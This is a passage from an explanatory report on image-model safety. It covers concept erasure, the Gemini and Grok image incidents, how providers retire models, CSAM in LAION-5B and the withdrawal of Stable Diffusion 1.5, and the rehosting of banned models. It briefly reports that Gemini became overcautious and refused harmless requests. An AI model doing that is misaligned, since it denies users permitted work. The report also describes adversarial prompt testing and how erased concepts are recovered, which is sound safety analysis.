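An erased subject can also reappear when the prompt asks for something else. After the further training, some of Suriyakumar and colleagues' models drew a car when the prompt asked for an aeroplane. They found this in at least one task with each of ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD, so UCE's good results in the table don't cover this problem. Someone who downloads a model with an erased subject and trains it on their own pictures may therefore get forbidden content without asking for it. A company that updates its own model can undo an earlier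 patch in the same way, so it needs to keep the test prompts for each past fix and rerun them after every update.

Newer methods try to erase concepts more thoroughly. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) reports that erasing a subject in many phrasings works better than erasing it by one keyword, and makes the subject much harder to recover with hostile prompts. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes a method that looks for the internal features connected with a concept. It resisted hostile prompts better than ESD and UCE, though ConceptPrune resisted them best. It also sometimes removed the whole person from the picture when it was meant to remove only the nudity. Developers have to test resistance to hostile prompts and to further training separately, since UCE was weak against the first but strong against the second.

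### Retraining, or switching the feature off

A developer can avoid hidden remnants by training a new model on data without the forbidden pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that developers usually prefer to update an existing model because training from scratch is expensive. Even after retraining, a user can add the missing subject back to an open-weight model with a LoRA.

Switching the feature off is the only fix here that is both fast and complete, and only the provider of a hosted model can do it. Google did this with its Gemini assistant in February 2024, about three weeks after adding image generation. Users had posted historically inaccurate pictures, such as German soldiers of the Second World War drawn as people of several races. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model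 had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people while it worked on the problem. It began restoring them in late August 2024, first for paying customers and with a newer model, Imagen 3. Users had lost a popular feature for six months because of an earlier attempt to make the pictures fairer. A quick correction to the instructions may not have been enough, or Google may have preferred to wait for the better model.

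### Grok in January 2026

xAI chose to restrict a feature in stages. Around the end of December 2025, many users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's assistant, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok replied in public with the edited pictures. On 9 January the company limited picture requests to Grok on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could do it and gave the company payment details for the rest, but it didn't change what the system would draw. People could also still use Grok's separate app without paying.

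On 14 January X announced that it had blocked all users, including paying ones, from using the Grok account to edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also promised to stop users from generating such pictures where they were illegal. By then the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

Reuters reporters who tested Grok after these changes could still get sexualised pictures of real people, sometimes after telling it that the person had not agreed. xAI didn't publish enough about the new block to show why. One likely reason is that the announcement concerned the Grok account on X, while the same picture tools were also available through the app and the website. A provider that retests a fix should send the same requests through every product that uses the model.

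## How do companies retire the image models they host?

Google and xAI responded to abuse by restricting what their systems would generate. Companies also retire whole models, but they usually announce this months ahead and do it to move customers to a newer model. The newer model can lack safeguards that the old one had, as well as add new ones.

Someone who makes pictures in ChatGPT may hardly notice when OpenAI retires an image model, because OpenAI chooses the model for them. A company that uses the API names the model in its own code, so its software can stop working on the day OpenAI shuts that model down.

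### What the labels mean

OpenAI now labels each of its models active, deprecated or shut down. A deprecated model still works until its shutdown date. The company no longer uses "legacy", its earlier label for models without updates.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses "legacy" differently. It sells access to Amazon's and other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, a legacy model is one that AWS has scheduled for retirement, which OpenAI would call deprecated. After its last day, the model reaches "end of life" and requests to it fail. In Google's *Gemini deprecations*, deprecation means Google has stopped supporting a model and will soon turn it off.

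Customers can lose access to a model before its announced retirement date. Once a Bedrock model becomes legacy, new customers can't adopt it, nobody can start further training on it, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. A shop that makes its catalogue pictures once a month could therefore lose access months before that date.

Something similar may have happened at Google. In a forum post, *Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 publisher models return 404* (2026), a developer reports that a new project could use Google's Gemini image models but not Imagen 4 Fast, part of its older Imagen family. The error was still occurring on 3 August 2026, two weeks before the earliest shutdown date. The developer asked whether new projects needed special permission, so the cause may have been a fault rather than a policy.

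### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models but only three for image models. Preview models, which are early versions offered for testing, may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it.

The three-month notice rule for image models is recent. OpenAI's list from the summer of 2026 did not put them in the three-month group, and OpenAI gave about six months' notice for the image models it was retiring then. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-Image-2 in November with 92 days' notice.

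AWS also changed its rules for models launched from 7 September 2026. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers earlier models, which stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months and spend at least six of them as legacy models. For newer models, customers have to check each model's information page, which gives the earliest possible end date, where there is one, and the notice period. This is six months for most models and 45 days for the rest.

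Google lists the earliest date on which it might retire a model and announces the exact date later. The list does not commit Google to a fixed notice period.

| Model | Available from | Retirement announced | Shutdown date | Notice | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 | 2022 (DALL-E 2) | 14 November 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 179 days | about 4 years (DALL-E 2) |
| GPT-Image-1 | – | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days | – |
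| GPT-Image-1.5 | 16 December 2025 | 2 June 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 182 days | 350 days |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 April 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 | 92 days | 295 days |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 15 August 2025 | 24 March 2026 | 17 August 2026 at the earliest | 146 days | at least 367 days |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | – | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 184 days | – |

In the table, the lifetimes of GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2 run from the dates in their snapshot names. Imagen 4's lifetime runs from the general release described in *Announcing Imagen 4 Fast* (Fortin and Odoom, 2025). Google's list gives 24 June 2025 instead, which would add 52 days to that lifetime.

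The shutdown dates are those the companies announced, and they can change. Google first listed 24 June 2026 for Imagen 4, while Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* gave 30 June as the deadline for cloud platform customers to stop using it. On 15 June, Google moved the date to 17 August, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which republishes Google's change log. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* later described 17 August as the earliest possible date.

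Google also postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the model it had recommended to many Imagen customers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for 14 September 2026 record that the date moved from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027. Customers who had hurried to meet the October deadline learned of the extension 18 days before that deadline.

### Replacements that are also about to go

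A customer who follows the provider's advice may have to switch models twice within a year. In its *Deprecation Reminder*, OpenAI suggested that DALL-E users try GPT-Image-1.5 or the smaller GPT-Image-1-mini. It scheduled both to shut down on 1 December 2026, less than seven months after DALL-E.

Customers leaving GPT-Image-1.5 had the same problem. In the summer, OpenAI recommended GPT-Image-2 as the replacement, but it deprecated that model on 10 November, three weeks before GPT-Image-1.5 was due to be retired. Customers who had followed the advice in June had to migrate again, while those who waited until mid-November could move straight to a version 2.6 model, which OpenAI now recommends as the replacement for both models.

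Google's customers faced a longer series of replacements. On 17 February 2026, Google Cloud told users of four Imagen 4 preview models to switch to the finished Imagen 4 or to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Thirty-five days later, it deprecated the finished Imagen 4. At that point Google planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in October, though it later postponed the retirement.

Customers can avoid some of this by comparing models' retirement dates as well as the images they produce. Google Cloud recommends Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image to customers leaving Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and says it will not retire the new model before 28 June 2027. OpenAI had not announced a retirement date for GPT-Image-2 when it first recommended the model, so the lack of a date does not guarantee that a model will stay available for long.

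### Why companies retire models

Companies give safety, simplicity and falling use as reasons for retiring models. Running costs are another likely reason.

OpenAI introduces its list by saying that it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. The evidence that safety drives the timing is weak, since a provider can put a newer filter in front of an old model. In OpenAI's tests, the larger of the 2.5 models was not significantly safer than Images 2.0, the generation that includes GPT-Image-2.

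The schedules also suggest that OpenAI did not consider its old image models urgent dangers. It reserves the right to retire a model faster for safety reasons, yet every OpenAI image model in the table got at least three months' notice. Google postponed the retirement of two models. When serious safety problems arose with Gemini's pictures of people and with Grok, the companies restricted the features within weeks without addressing retirement.

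Retirement may still help safety indirectly. When someone finds a new way to make abusive pictures, the provider has to test every model it still offers and may have to adjust each one's filters. With fewer models, it can do this sooner. Moving from Imagen to Google's Gemini image models also removes a choice that could weaken safety, because Imagen made its watermark optional and the Gemini models always add the SynthID watermark.

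Cost is a plausible reason for retiring old models, but the companies publish too little to confirm it. A provider has to keep machines ready for an old model even when few people use it. Ten machines at $10 an hour each, for example, would cost $876,000 a year. If customers requested 12 million pictures that year, each would cost about 7.3 cents to make, more than the roughly 4 cents OpenAI charges for a medium-quality picture. If they requested 120 million and the same machines could handle them, each would cost less than a cent.

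AWS's pricing fits this explanation. Under its older rules, a model that has had legacy status for at least three months can enter "extended access", during which its developer may charge more. The higher price may reflect the cost of serving fewer customers, but it also encourages them to leave. OpenAI mentioned declining use when it retired a group of old text models, but not when it retired its image models.

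There is stronger evidence that companies retire models to give customers a simpler choice. OpenAI gave this reason, together with reliability, for the group of retirements that included GPT-Image-1. Google Cloud's notice of 24 March 2026 covered 14 model names in the Imagen family, some several generations old, and recommended one replacement for all of them. This shortens the list, but some customers had chosen an old model for something the new one couldn't do.

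### What customers lost

One developer's app relied on Imagen 3 for mask-based editing, in which the user supplies a second picture, the mask, that marks the area the model may change. A furniture shop, for example, can mask the wall behind a sofa and change the wall's colour without altering the sofa. In *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30* (2026), the developer complains that the recommended replacement doesn't appear to accept masks and that Imagen 4 has no version for this kind of editing.

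Another developer in the thread planned to move to a FLUX model and found that describing the area in words was less accurate. These are only two complaints, and neither person had confirmation from Google. Still, a customer who needs the rest of the picture left untouched could reasonably refuse a replacement that only takes written instructions.

In *Imagen 4.0 deprecation and Canada-hosted alternatives*, a developer with clients who require their models to run in Canada writes that Imagen 4 seemed to be Google's only image generator available there. Without an alternative, the developer expected to remove image generation for those clients. Google Cloud expanded the availability of two newer image models on 31 August, two months after the original June deadline, but its notice doesn't list the locations.

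Customers who had trained a model on their own pictures also lost that work. Google Cloud announced on 14 October 2025 that it would end the training of Imagen on a particular subject or style on 31 December, 78 days later. It suggested an ordinary Gemini image model as a substitute for most uses. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down any versions that customers have trained further.

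Some services have no successor. OpenAI listed no recommended replacement for its Sora 2 video models, which it scheduled to shut down on 24 September 2026 along with the API for making videos.

A less obvious loss in moving from Imagen to Gemini is the setting that controlled whether the model drew people. According to Google's migration guide, the Gemini image models don't support this setting and allow pictures of people by default. Suppose a company had set Imagen to refuse people in a children's colouring-book app, so that no child could request a picture of a classmate. If the developer deletes the unsupported setting to make the new code work, the app loses that protection. The safety settings also have a different format, so the developer can't copy them across and has to set them again.

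### How a request fails after a model changes or ends

A company that names a dated snapshot in its code should get the same model until that snapshot is retired. After that, its requests return errors and its customers see missing pictures, so somebody at the company will soon investigate.

If the provider points an alias at a new model, software that uses the alias keeps running without an error, but the pictures change, and what the model refuses may change too. The company that runs the software may not notice until a customer complains, and any safety tests it ran apply only to the old model.

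Using an alias doesn't necessarily protect a company from a model shutdown. OpenAI is retiring the alias `gpt-image-2` on the same day as its dated snapshot, and `chatgpt-image-latest` was due to shut down on 1 December 2026 despite the "latest" in its name.

Google has also announced that it will automatically redirect requests for some older models to newer ones, so far only for text and video models. Its notice of 8 October 2026 covers two Gemini text models. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, lists the same arrangement for a video model from 3 December, with customers paying the newer model's rates. A company whose software requests an old model by name can then receive a different model at a different price.

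| What the company's code names | What happens | How the company finds out |
|---|---|---|
| A dated snapshot | The same model answers until shutdown, then requests fail | Pictures stop appearing |
| An alias that the provider updates | A newer model starts answering | Someone notices that the pictures have changed |
| An alias that the provider retires | Requests fail | Pictures stop appearing |
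| An old name that the provider redirects | A newer model answers, possibly at a different price | An announcement, a different bill or changed pictures |

A model can change even when its name includes a date. Google Cloud announced improvements to `virtual-try-on-preview-08-04`, its model for showing clothes on a person, in September, October and December 2025 without changing the name. It announced one of these updates on 9 October, nine days after making it. The changes concerned body shape, shoes and the look of garments, and a company comparing its results from month to month could have mistaken them for random variation. The model was a preview, so customers had less reason to expect stability.

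Developers often write software that tries a second model when the first returns an error, so that customers still get their pictures. When the first model is shut down, this automatic fallback hides an otherwise obvious failure and sends every request to the second model, which the company may have tested only briefly. The software should report each use of the fallback and stop using it after a fixed time unless someone approves the change.

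### Testing the replacement for safety as well as quality

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching, but doesn't mention comparing which requests each model refuses. The following procedure adds that comparison and assumes 92 days' notice, as with GPT-Image-2.

1. **Find every use of the old model (first week).** The company searches its code for the old name, including fallbacks and rarely used tools. OpenAI's list of models also has a field for the shutdown date, which a program can check every day and report to a shared mailbox.

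2. **Save a record of the old model (second week).** The company needs the prompts, settings and finished pictures, because it can't make more after shutdown. It should record refusals too. Prompts from real customers may contain personal information, so the company should remove it or write similar prompts instead.

3. **Move each setting across by hand.** For every option in the old code, someone writes down what it did and how the new service achieves the same thing. If the old service could block pictures of people and the new one can't, the company needs its own check on prompts and finished pictures before it switches.

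4. **Test three groups of prompts (next three weeks).** Ordinary prompts show whether the pictures are as good. Harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones, such as a request for a medical drawing, show whether the new service refuses too much. Hostile prompts, including every kind that has caused trouble before, show whether it refuses too little. The company should choose all the prompts before running either model.

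5. **Move customers gradually (next four weeks).** The company might send 5% of requests to the new model, then 25%, and watch refusals, complaints and reports of abuse at each step. It can return to the old model if something goes wrong, but only before the shutdown.

These steps take nine weeks and leave about four for delays. A company that starts a month late would have almost none.

A small test can mislead in the fourth step. Suppose the old service produces a forbidden picture for 1% of hostile prompts and the new one does so for 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a company needs about 2,300 prompts for each service. The 4,600 pictures cost $184 at 4 cents each, and checking them at 10 seconds each takes nearly 13 hours.

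A small firm can learn something from fewer prompts. If 300 hostile prompts produce no forbidden picture, the true rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 1%. The test does not cover kinds of abuse the firm left out, and it would probably miss a fault that affects one prompt in a thousand.

A company should ask the provider for permission before testing hostile prompts, because the provider's monitoring may flag the requests and suspend the account. The company should never try to produce child sexual abuse material, because making such pictures is a crime in many countries even as a test. It can instead check that its own reporting and blocking tools work, and ask the provider for the provider's test results.

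The company should keep the prompts and repeat the tests after the switch. With a model lifetime of 295 days, it may have to do all this again within a year.

### Access after the shutdown date

Some customers may be able to use a model after its public shutdown date. OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity, which means machines set aside for them. According to AWS, requests to a Bedrock model that has reached its end of life fail "unless there is a private arrangement" between the customer and the model's developer. Neither company gives prices for these arrangements or says how many customers have them.

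Paying for continued access to a model helps a company that needs more time to switch, such as a hospital whose approved software depends on that model. The sale of this access is also another reason to doubt that safety is the main motive for ordinary retirements, since a provider would be unlikely to sell access to a model it considered dangerous. However, a provider could decide that a model is acceptable for a few known customers but too risky for everyone else.

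The same model can also have different end dates on different platforms. Google listed 25 June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for two preview image models on its developer API, but retired them on its cloud platform on 17 July. AWS warns that its dates may differ from those of a model's developer and that a model may remain available in some regions after leaving others. An abuser or a careless customer might therefore still be able to use a retired model on another platform or in another region.

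Shutting down a model also does not by itself delete its weights. The provider needs to keep them to serve customers with private access, and it may want them for research or for investigating old pictures. Somebody could steal the weights as long as the provider keeps them, so a retired model needs the same protection as an active one. A company that has no use for the weights can delete them, including the backups.

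Anlatan instead published the weights of NovelAI's retired anime models. Former customers can keep using the models on their own machines, but the company has given up control over how people use them.

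## Can an image model be withdrawn once people have downloaded it?

Developers and model hubs can delete the copies of a model's weights that they host, but not the copies on other people's machines, and anyone who kept the file can upload it again. The best-documented attempt to withdraw an image model concerns Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December 2023 a researcher reported finding images of child sexual abuse in the dataset behind it and urged websites to stop offering it. The company that had put it on Hugging Face removed it eight months later, but people went on downloading other copies millions of times a month.

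### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. The non-profit LAION published only the links and captions, so anyone who trains a model on the list has to download the pictures from the original websites. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, such a dataset is hard to clean or recall because no central body hosts the pictures.

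Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared the dataset's pictures with databases of known abuse images. Besides ordinary hashes, he used Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which can also match slightly altered copies. He found further candidates with classifiers and by looking for similar pictures. The researchers did not view the abuse images. They reported their matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

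*Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that the search found more than 3,200 suspected illegal images. Outside checks confirmed about a third of them.

404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) quotes a passage in which Thiel writes that these images probably influence the model's output, but not necessarily by much, because a model can also combine what it learned separately about sexual activity and about children. He was more worried about repeated copies of one image, since they can reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

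In a 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, the child-safety non-profit Thorn calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 "a uniquely high risk" because its developers trained it on images of child sexual abuse, and on explicit pictures of adults alongside ordinary pictures of children. Deleting the abuse images before training would therefore have removed only part of the danger.

### Cleaning the dataset

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the Stanford report came out, and published a cleaned version on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) explains that child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links. In early 2023, LAION had calculated a hash for every picture on its list, so it could find matches without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, about one in every 2.6 million, including 1,008 that the Stanford team had confirmed.

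LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links probably no longer work, but the figure covers only images that its partners already knew about. To catch some of the others, LAION also deleted entries that an automatic score rated at least 95% likely to be unsafe and whose text contained suspicious words. This removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the list. A stricter version lowers the threshold to 45% to remove most sexual content, and omits about 3% of the original list.

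People who still have the old list can compare it with the new one and delete any entries missing from the new list. Those entries include tens of millions of harmless links, so the comparison doesn't give anyone a usable index of illegal pictures.

LAION also complains that it learned of the findings from the press only a day before publication, although the researchers had known about the links for weeks or months. Thiel told Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that the work began in about September. An earlier warning might have let LAION withdraw the list sooner. But 404 Media reports that LAION's lead engineer had already told a researcher there was no guarantee the filters had caught everything.

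The cleaned list helps people who train new models, but it doesn't change models already trained on the old list. Thiel praised LAION's work and said the next step was to stop distributing the "tainted models".

### Runway removes Stable Diffusion 1.5

Thiel had asked for this from the beginning. He told O'Brien and Hadero that legitimate platforms could stop offering versions of the model, particularly those that lack safeguards and are often used to make abusive images. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a broader demand covering every model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without proper safeguards. Meeting it would mean checking a very large number of models made by different people.

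Runway, a New York AI company, removed the original from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, a day before the cleaned dataset appeared. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available. His question may have prompted the removal, but Runway didn't say so.

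Other websites had copies of the model, and Runway's notice that it no longer maintained the model gave them no reason to delete those copies. A warning that the model was dangerous would have given them one. Stability AI, the company people associate with Stable Diffusion, was in no better position to recall the model. It said in 2023 that it had not released this version and hosted only filtered ones.

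The model remained popular after its removal. Several months later it was still being downloaded over 3 million times a month, according to Hawkins and colleagues, nearly three times as often as the newer FLUX.1-dev. In November 2024 Thorn wrote that offenders in dark-web communities still made AI-generated CSAM mainly with models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some of Thorn's evidence may predate the removal, but offenders who already had the file had no reason to stop using it. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had predicted this the year before. He told O'Brien and Hadero, "We can't take that back," and explained that many people already had the model on their own machines.

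### 23,947 models advertised for prohibited uses

People still often build on old models. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model hubs, including Civitai and Hugging Face, for models whose makers advertise them for prohibited uses. The models they found date from October 2022 to May 2026.

They compiled a list of prohibited uses from the rules of seven hubs. The eighth, an archive site that lists models from other hubs, publishes no rules. They then searched the hubs for 99 words connected with those uses and collected 42,906 checkpoints and LoRAs. Using the models' names, tags, descriptions and sample pictures, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified 28,948 that make pictures from text, of which 23,947 were advertised for at least one prohibited use.

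Two people checked 500 randomly chosen models at each step. In the first step, every model GPT-5 accepted was a text-to-image model, but it missed about a tenth of such models. In the second step, 88.2% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it assigned 93.7% of the labels it should have. It sometimes misread warnings, for example by treating a request not to use a model for political manipulation as an advertisement for that use.

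Wang, Xu and Lin counted a use as prohibited if any of the seven hubs prohibits or restricts it, so the total may include models that are legal and allowed by their own hub. The largest group, with 17,499 models, covers sexualised poses and similar content, which only three of the seven hubs restrict. Models in smaller groups are harder to defend, including 935 that GPT-5 labelled as made to imitate real people and 1,105 that it labelled as depicting minors in sexual contexts. A model can belong to several groups.

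Most of the models, 22,135 of them, disclose their base model.

| Base model | Models built on it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 (2022) | 4,812 | 21.7% |
| SDXL (2023) and models derived from it | 14,246 | 64.4% |
| FLUX.1 (2024) | 1,844 | 8.3% |
| All others | 1,233 | 5.6% |

More than a fifth depend on the first two generations of Stable Diffusion. The study doesn't separate version 1.5 from the rest, and the table doesn't show what people choose today because older base models have had more time to accumulate variants. But 95% of all the models in the study are LoRAs, which don't work without a base model. Anyone who wants to use an old LoRA needs a copy of the old base model, which gives people a reason to keep sharing it.

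Withdrawing the specialised models would also leave much of the ability to make harmful images in place. Wang, Xu and Lin tested 170 of them and 18 base models on 34 harmful prompts, and another AI model scored the harmfulness of each picture from 1 to 5. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on prompts for their advertised use, while the base models averaged 3.07. The base models' average appears to cover all 34 prompts, so the choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. But a LoRA trained on a private person's photographs adds an important ability that these averages don't show, because it can draw her face, which the base model has never learned.

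### How many models survive a ban?

Wang, Xu and Lin report that hubs had mirrored 9,760 models, or 40.76% of the total, from elsewhere. Of these, 8,318 are on the archive site, which holds only mirrored models. On the other seven hubs, 1,442 of 15,629 models, or 9%, are labelled as coming from another hub. The study counts each copy separately, so these figures give the share of listings that are copies, not the share of models that have a copy elsewhere. Another 2,093 models had descriptions that linked to the same model on other hubs.

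Of the 8,318 models on the archive site, 997 (11.99%) were still available there after Civitai had removed them. They make up about 4% of all the models in the study. These percentages don't measure the survival rate of banned models, which would require knowing how many Civitai banned in total, including those that nobody copied. The 997 models do show that a ban on one hub often fails to end public access.

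New rules can also prompt people to copy models before a ban takes effect. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. That month had more new entries than any other in the study. The archive site received 62% of them, and 79% of those arrived on 24 April. Civitai had about as many new models of this kind in May (446) as in April (451).

Wang, Xu and Lin describe this as a migration, and suggest that the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of site. But copying a model to an archive doesn't remove it from Civitai, and a few people copying in bulk could produce the same jump in one day. Bulk copying also fits what happened the next month. In May, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people and promised uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models. 404 Media reports that users organised in a group with hundreds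 of members on Discord, a chat service, to save the models and upload them elsewhere. A long notice period helps the customers of a hosted model, but notice before a ban on downloadable models gives people time to copy them.

The study probably misses some models and counts others more than once. A keyword search can't find a model whose maker hides its purpose, and the researchers found 66 that disguised sensitive words in their names. They also left out models that only edit existing pictures, which someone could use to undress a person in a photograph. For these reasons, they call their total of 23,947 a lower bound. But they counted every version and every copy on another hub separately, so the number of distinct models could be well below that.

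### What removal still achieves

Removing a model from a hub works best against people who were not looking for that particular model. Downloads are concentrated in a few well-known models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models on its site, about 0.01% of the total, receive 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models have had fewer than 200 downloads. When a hub removes one of these popular models, people no longer come across it in searches there, and programs that fetch it by name stop working until their developers choose another model.

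Removing a model from a hub does much less good if developers can switch to an identical copy, as the later downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggest many did. A hub that removes a model because it is dangerous also has to remove exact copies under other names. In Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, Thorn lists removing models among the steps that builders and hosting sites can take.

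Banning the most active uploaders may achieve more than deleting their models one by one. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged as celebrity likenesses on Civitai, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. One user had uploaded 975 of them, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one. Wang, Xu and Lin found a similar concentration among the archived files they traced, 3,820 of which came from 424 accounts. About 80% of the collections containing these files had a missing or empty description, so moderators who rely on keywords or user reports could easily miss them.

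Commercial services that run downloaded models for customers can also intervene. Wang, Xu and Lin found 3,930 of the models available through two such services. A service can drop a model and end its own customers' access, as OpenAI can with its models. It can also add its own checks. In a test of six of the models, Stable Diffusion's own safety checker reacted to only 16.7% of 204 attempts to make a harmful picture, while the best of four newer methods reacted to 96.1%. The test included no harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how often these methods would interfere with ordinary requests.

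Removal also ends official support, and new programs may not work with the model, so it gradually becomes less convenient to use. Once the official page is gone, honest users may have to get the file from a stranger and may no longer find the developer's hash to check it against. If that copy is an old pickle file, loading it could run hostile code.

Removing a popular model from hubs can't make it disappear. Suppose that 3,000 people have a copy and that each has an independent 1% chance of ever sharing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^3000, or about 1 in 12 trillion. Removal also doesn't affect what people make in private with the copies they have. Unless criminal law also applies to people who possess or share the model, removal can only make it harder to find.

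### Decisions before release

Filtering the training data is the earliest safeguard. Stability AI says it removes unsafe content before training, and O'Brien and Hadero report that newer versions of Stable Diffusion make it much harder to create harmful pictures. LAION concluded from its own failure that automatic filters are not enough. It recommends that anyone who collects pictures from the web also check them against lists from child-protection organisations.

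Even if a search finds every abuse image in the training data, a model may still be able to generate new ones. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) explains that a model trained on pictures of children and on adult sexual content may combine the two. Thorn and other organisations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and the paper notes that many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow such recommendations. Before this study, nobody had tested whether the measure works. In a summary of the research, CISPA, a German research centre for information security, criticises companies for not disclosing which child-safety measures they have adopted or how effective they are.

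A developer could instead remove adult sexual content from the training data, as LAION's stricter dataset largely does. This limits a general-purpose model less than removing images of children would, since people have many innocent reasons to generate them. Neither approach is enough on its own once the weights are public, because someone can train the missing content back in.

Gated access means people must identify themselves and accept conditions before downloading. LAION does this with its cleaned dataset, which it gives only to people who state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. A developer can do the same with a model. With 100 approved users and the same 1% chance that each shares the file, there is a 37% chance that nobody does. Marking each copy so that the developer can trace a leak might lower that 1% chance. Gating suits a model meant for a small group of researchers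 much better than one meant for millions of people.

Licences allow anyone to download the model but forbid certain uses. They give a developer grounds to demand that a website remove a copy, as Anlatan did under copyright law after the NovelAI leak. They do little to stop somebody who already intends to break the law, and their terms can get lost as people build on one another's work. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to become more permissive from a base model to its descendants, sometimes contrary to the original terms. One IBM language model had 146 descendants, in a family spanning five generations. The study covers all kinds of AI models, so the pattern may differ for image models.

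In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, studies how people misuse it, and then decides whether to publish the weights. This takes time, and the developer can't learn from hosted use what people could do by training the model further. But it can still withdraw the model, which is no longer possible after the weights are published. In 2022, Google decided not to make its Imagen model public after an audit of the LAION dataset used in its training found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

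Hubs could also agree in advance to act together. Wang, Xu and Lin propose that they share hashes of the models they remove, track copies and notify one another of removals. In 2023, Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested hashing harmful models and said that nobody was doing it. Hashes would catch only unchanged copies, so hubs would also need to compare the weights themselves, much as a tester can look for NovelAI's weights in a merged model.

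An agreement of this kind would have to begin with uses that every participant already restricts. All seven hubs with published rules restrict likenesses of real people, for example, but they disagree about lawful adult content. The archive site, which has no published rules, would have little reason to join. Enforcement by a single hub can still help. Civitai, which adopted Thorn's child-safety principles, said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. On the two hubs they studied, Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic pictures of minors.

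### The case for publishing weights

Most adaptations of open-weight models don't advertise an abusive purpose. Of the 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues labelled, about 10% had names or descriptions that pointed to sexual content, a real person's likeness or both. For FLUX the share was 31%. Some makers probably hide what their models are for, but on these figures a ban on publishing weights would still affect many more ordinary projects than abusive ones. Businesses also depend on open models. More than 30% of Fortune 500 companies have verified accounts on Hugging Face, although that figure covers every kind of model, not only image generators.

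LAION founder Christoph Schuhmann argues that open resources prevent a few powerful companies from controlling AI. People who depend on a hosted image model have reason to agree when its provider retires it. Those who run a model themselves also keep their pictures private.

Openness also makes it easier to discover problems. Thiel could search LAION-5B because anyone could obtain it, whereas outsiders can't search a dataset that a company keeps private. Much of the research on erasing concepts and comparing models' risks depended on downloadable weights.

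These are good reasons to publish weights, but weaker reasons to keep offering Stable Diffusion 1.5 to everyone. Most of its lawful users could move to a later open-weight model with cleaner training data, though some would lose LoRAs made for the old one or need a better graphics card. Researchers who need to compare new models with old ones could get it through gated access. A hub that restricted the model this way would inconvenience some honest users and would not stop offenders who already have the file, but new users would no longer find it by default.

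## What do laws and standards require on security and old models?

EU, UK and US laws impose few duties to protect an image model's weights and no general duty to retire an old model. They deal mainly with illegal images, personal data and hacking. But since 2 December 2026, EU law has been able to force a provider to fix or withdraw a system that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. A new British offence, once in force, will also apply to people who keep, on their own computers, models made to generate child abuse images.

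### Security duties in the EU

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires cybersecurity only for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, and an ordinary image generator isn't one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this requirement. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

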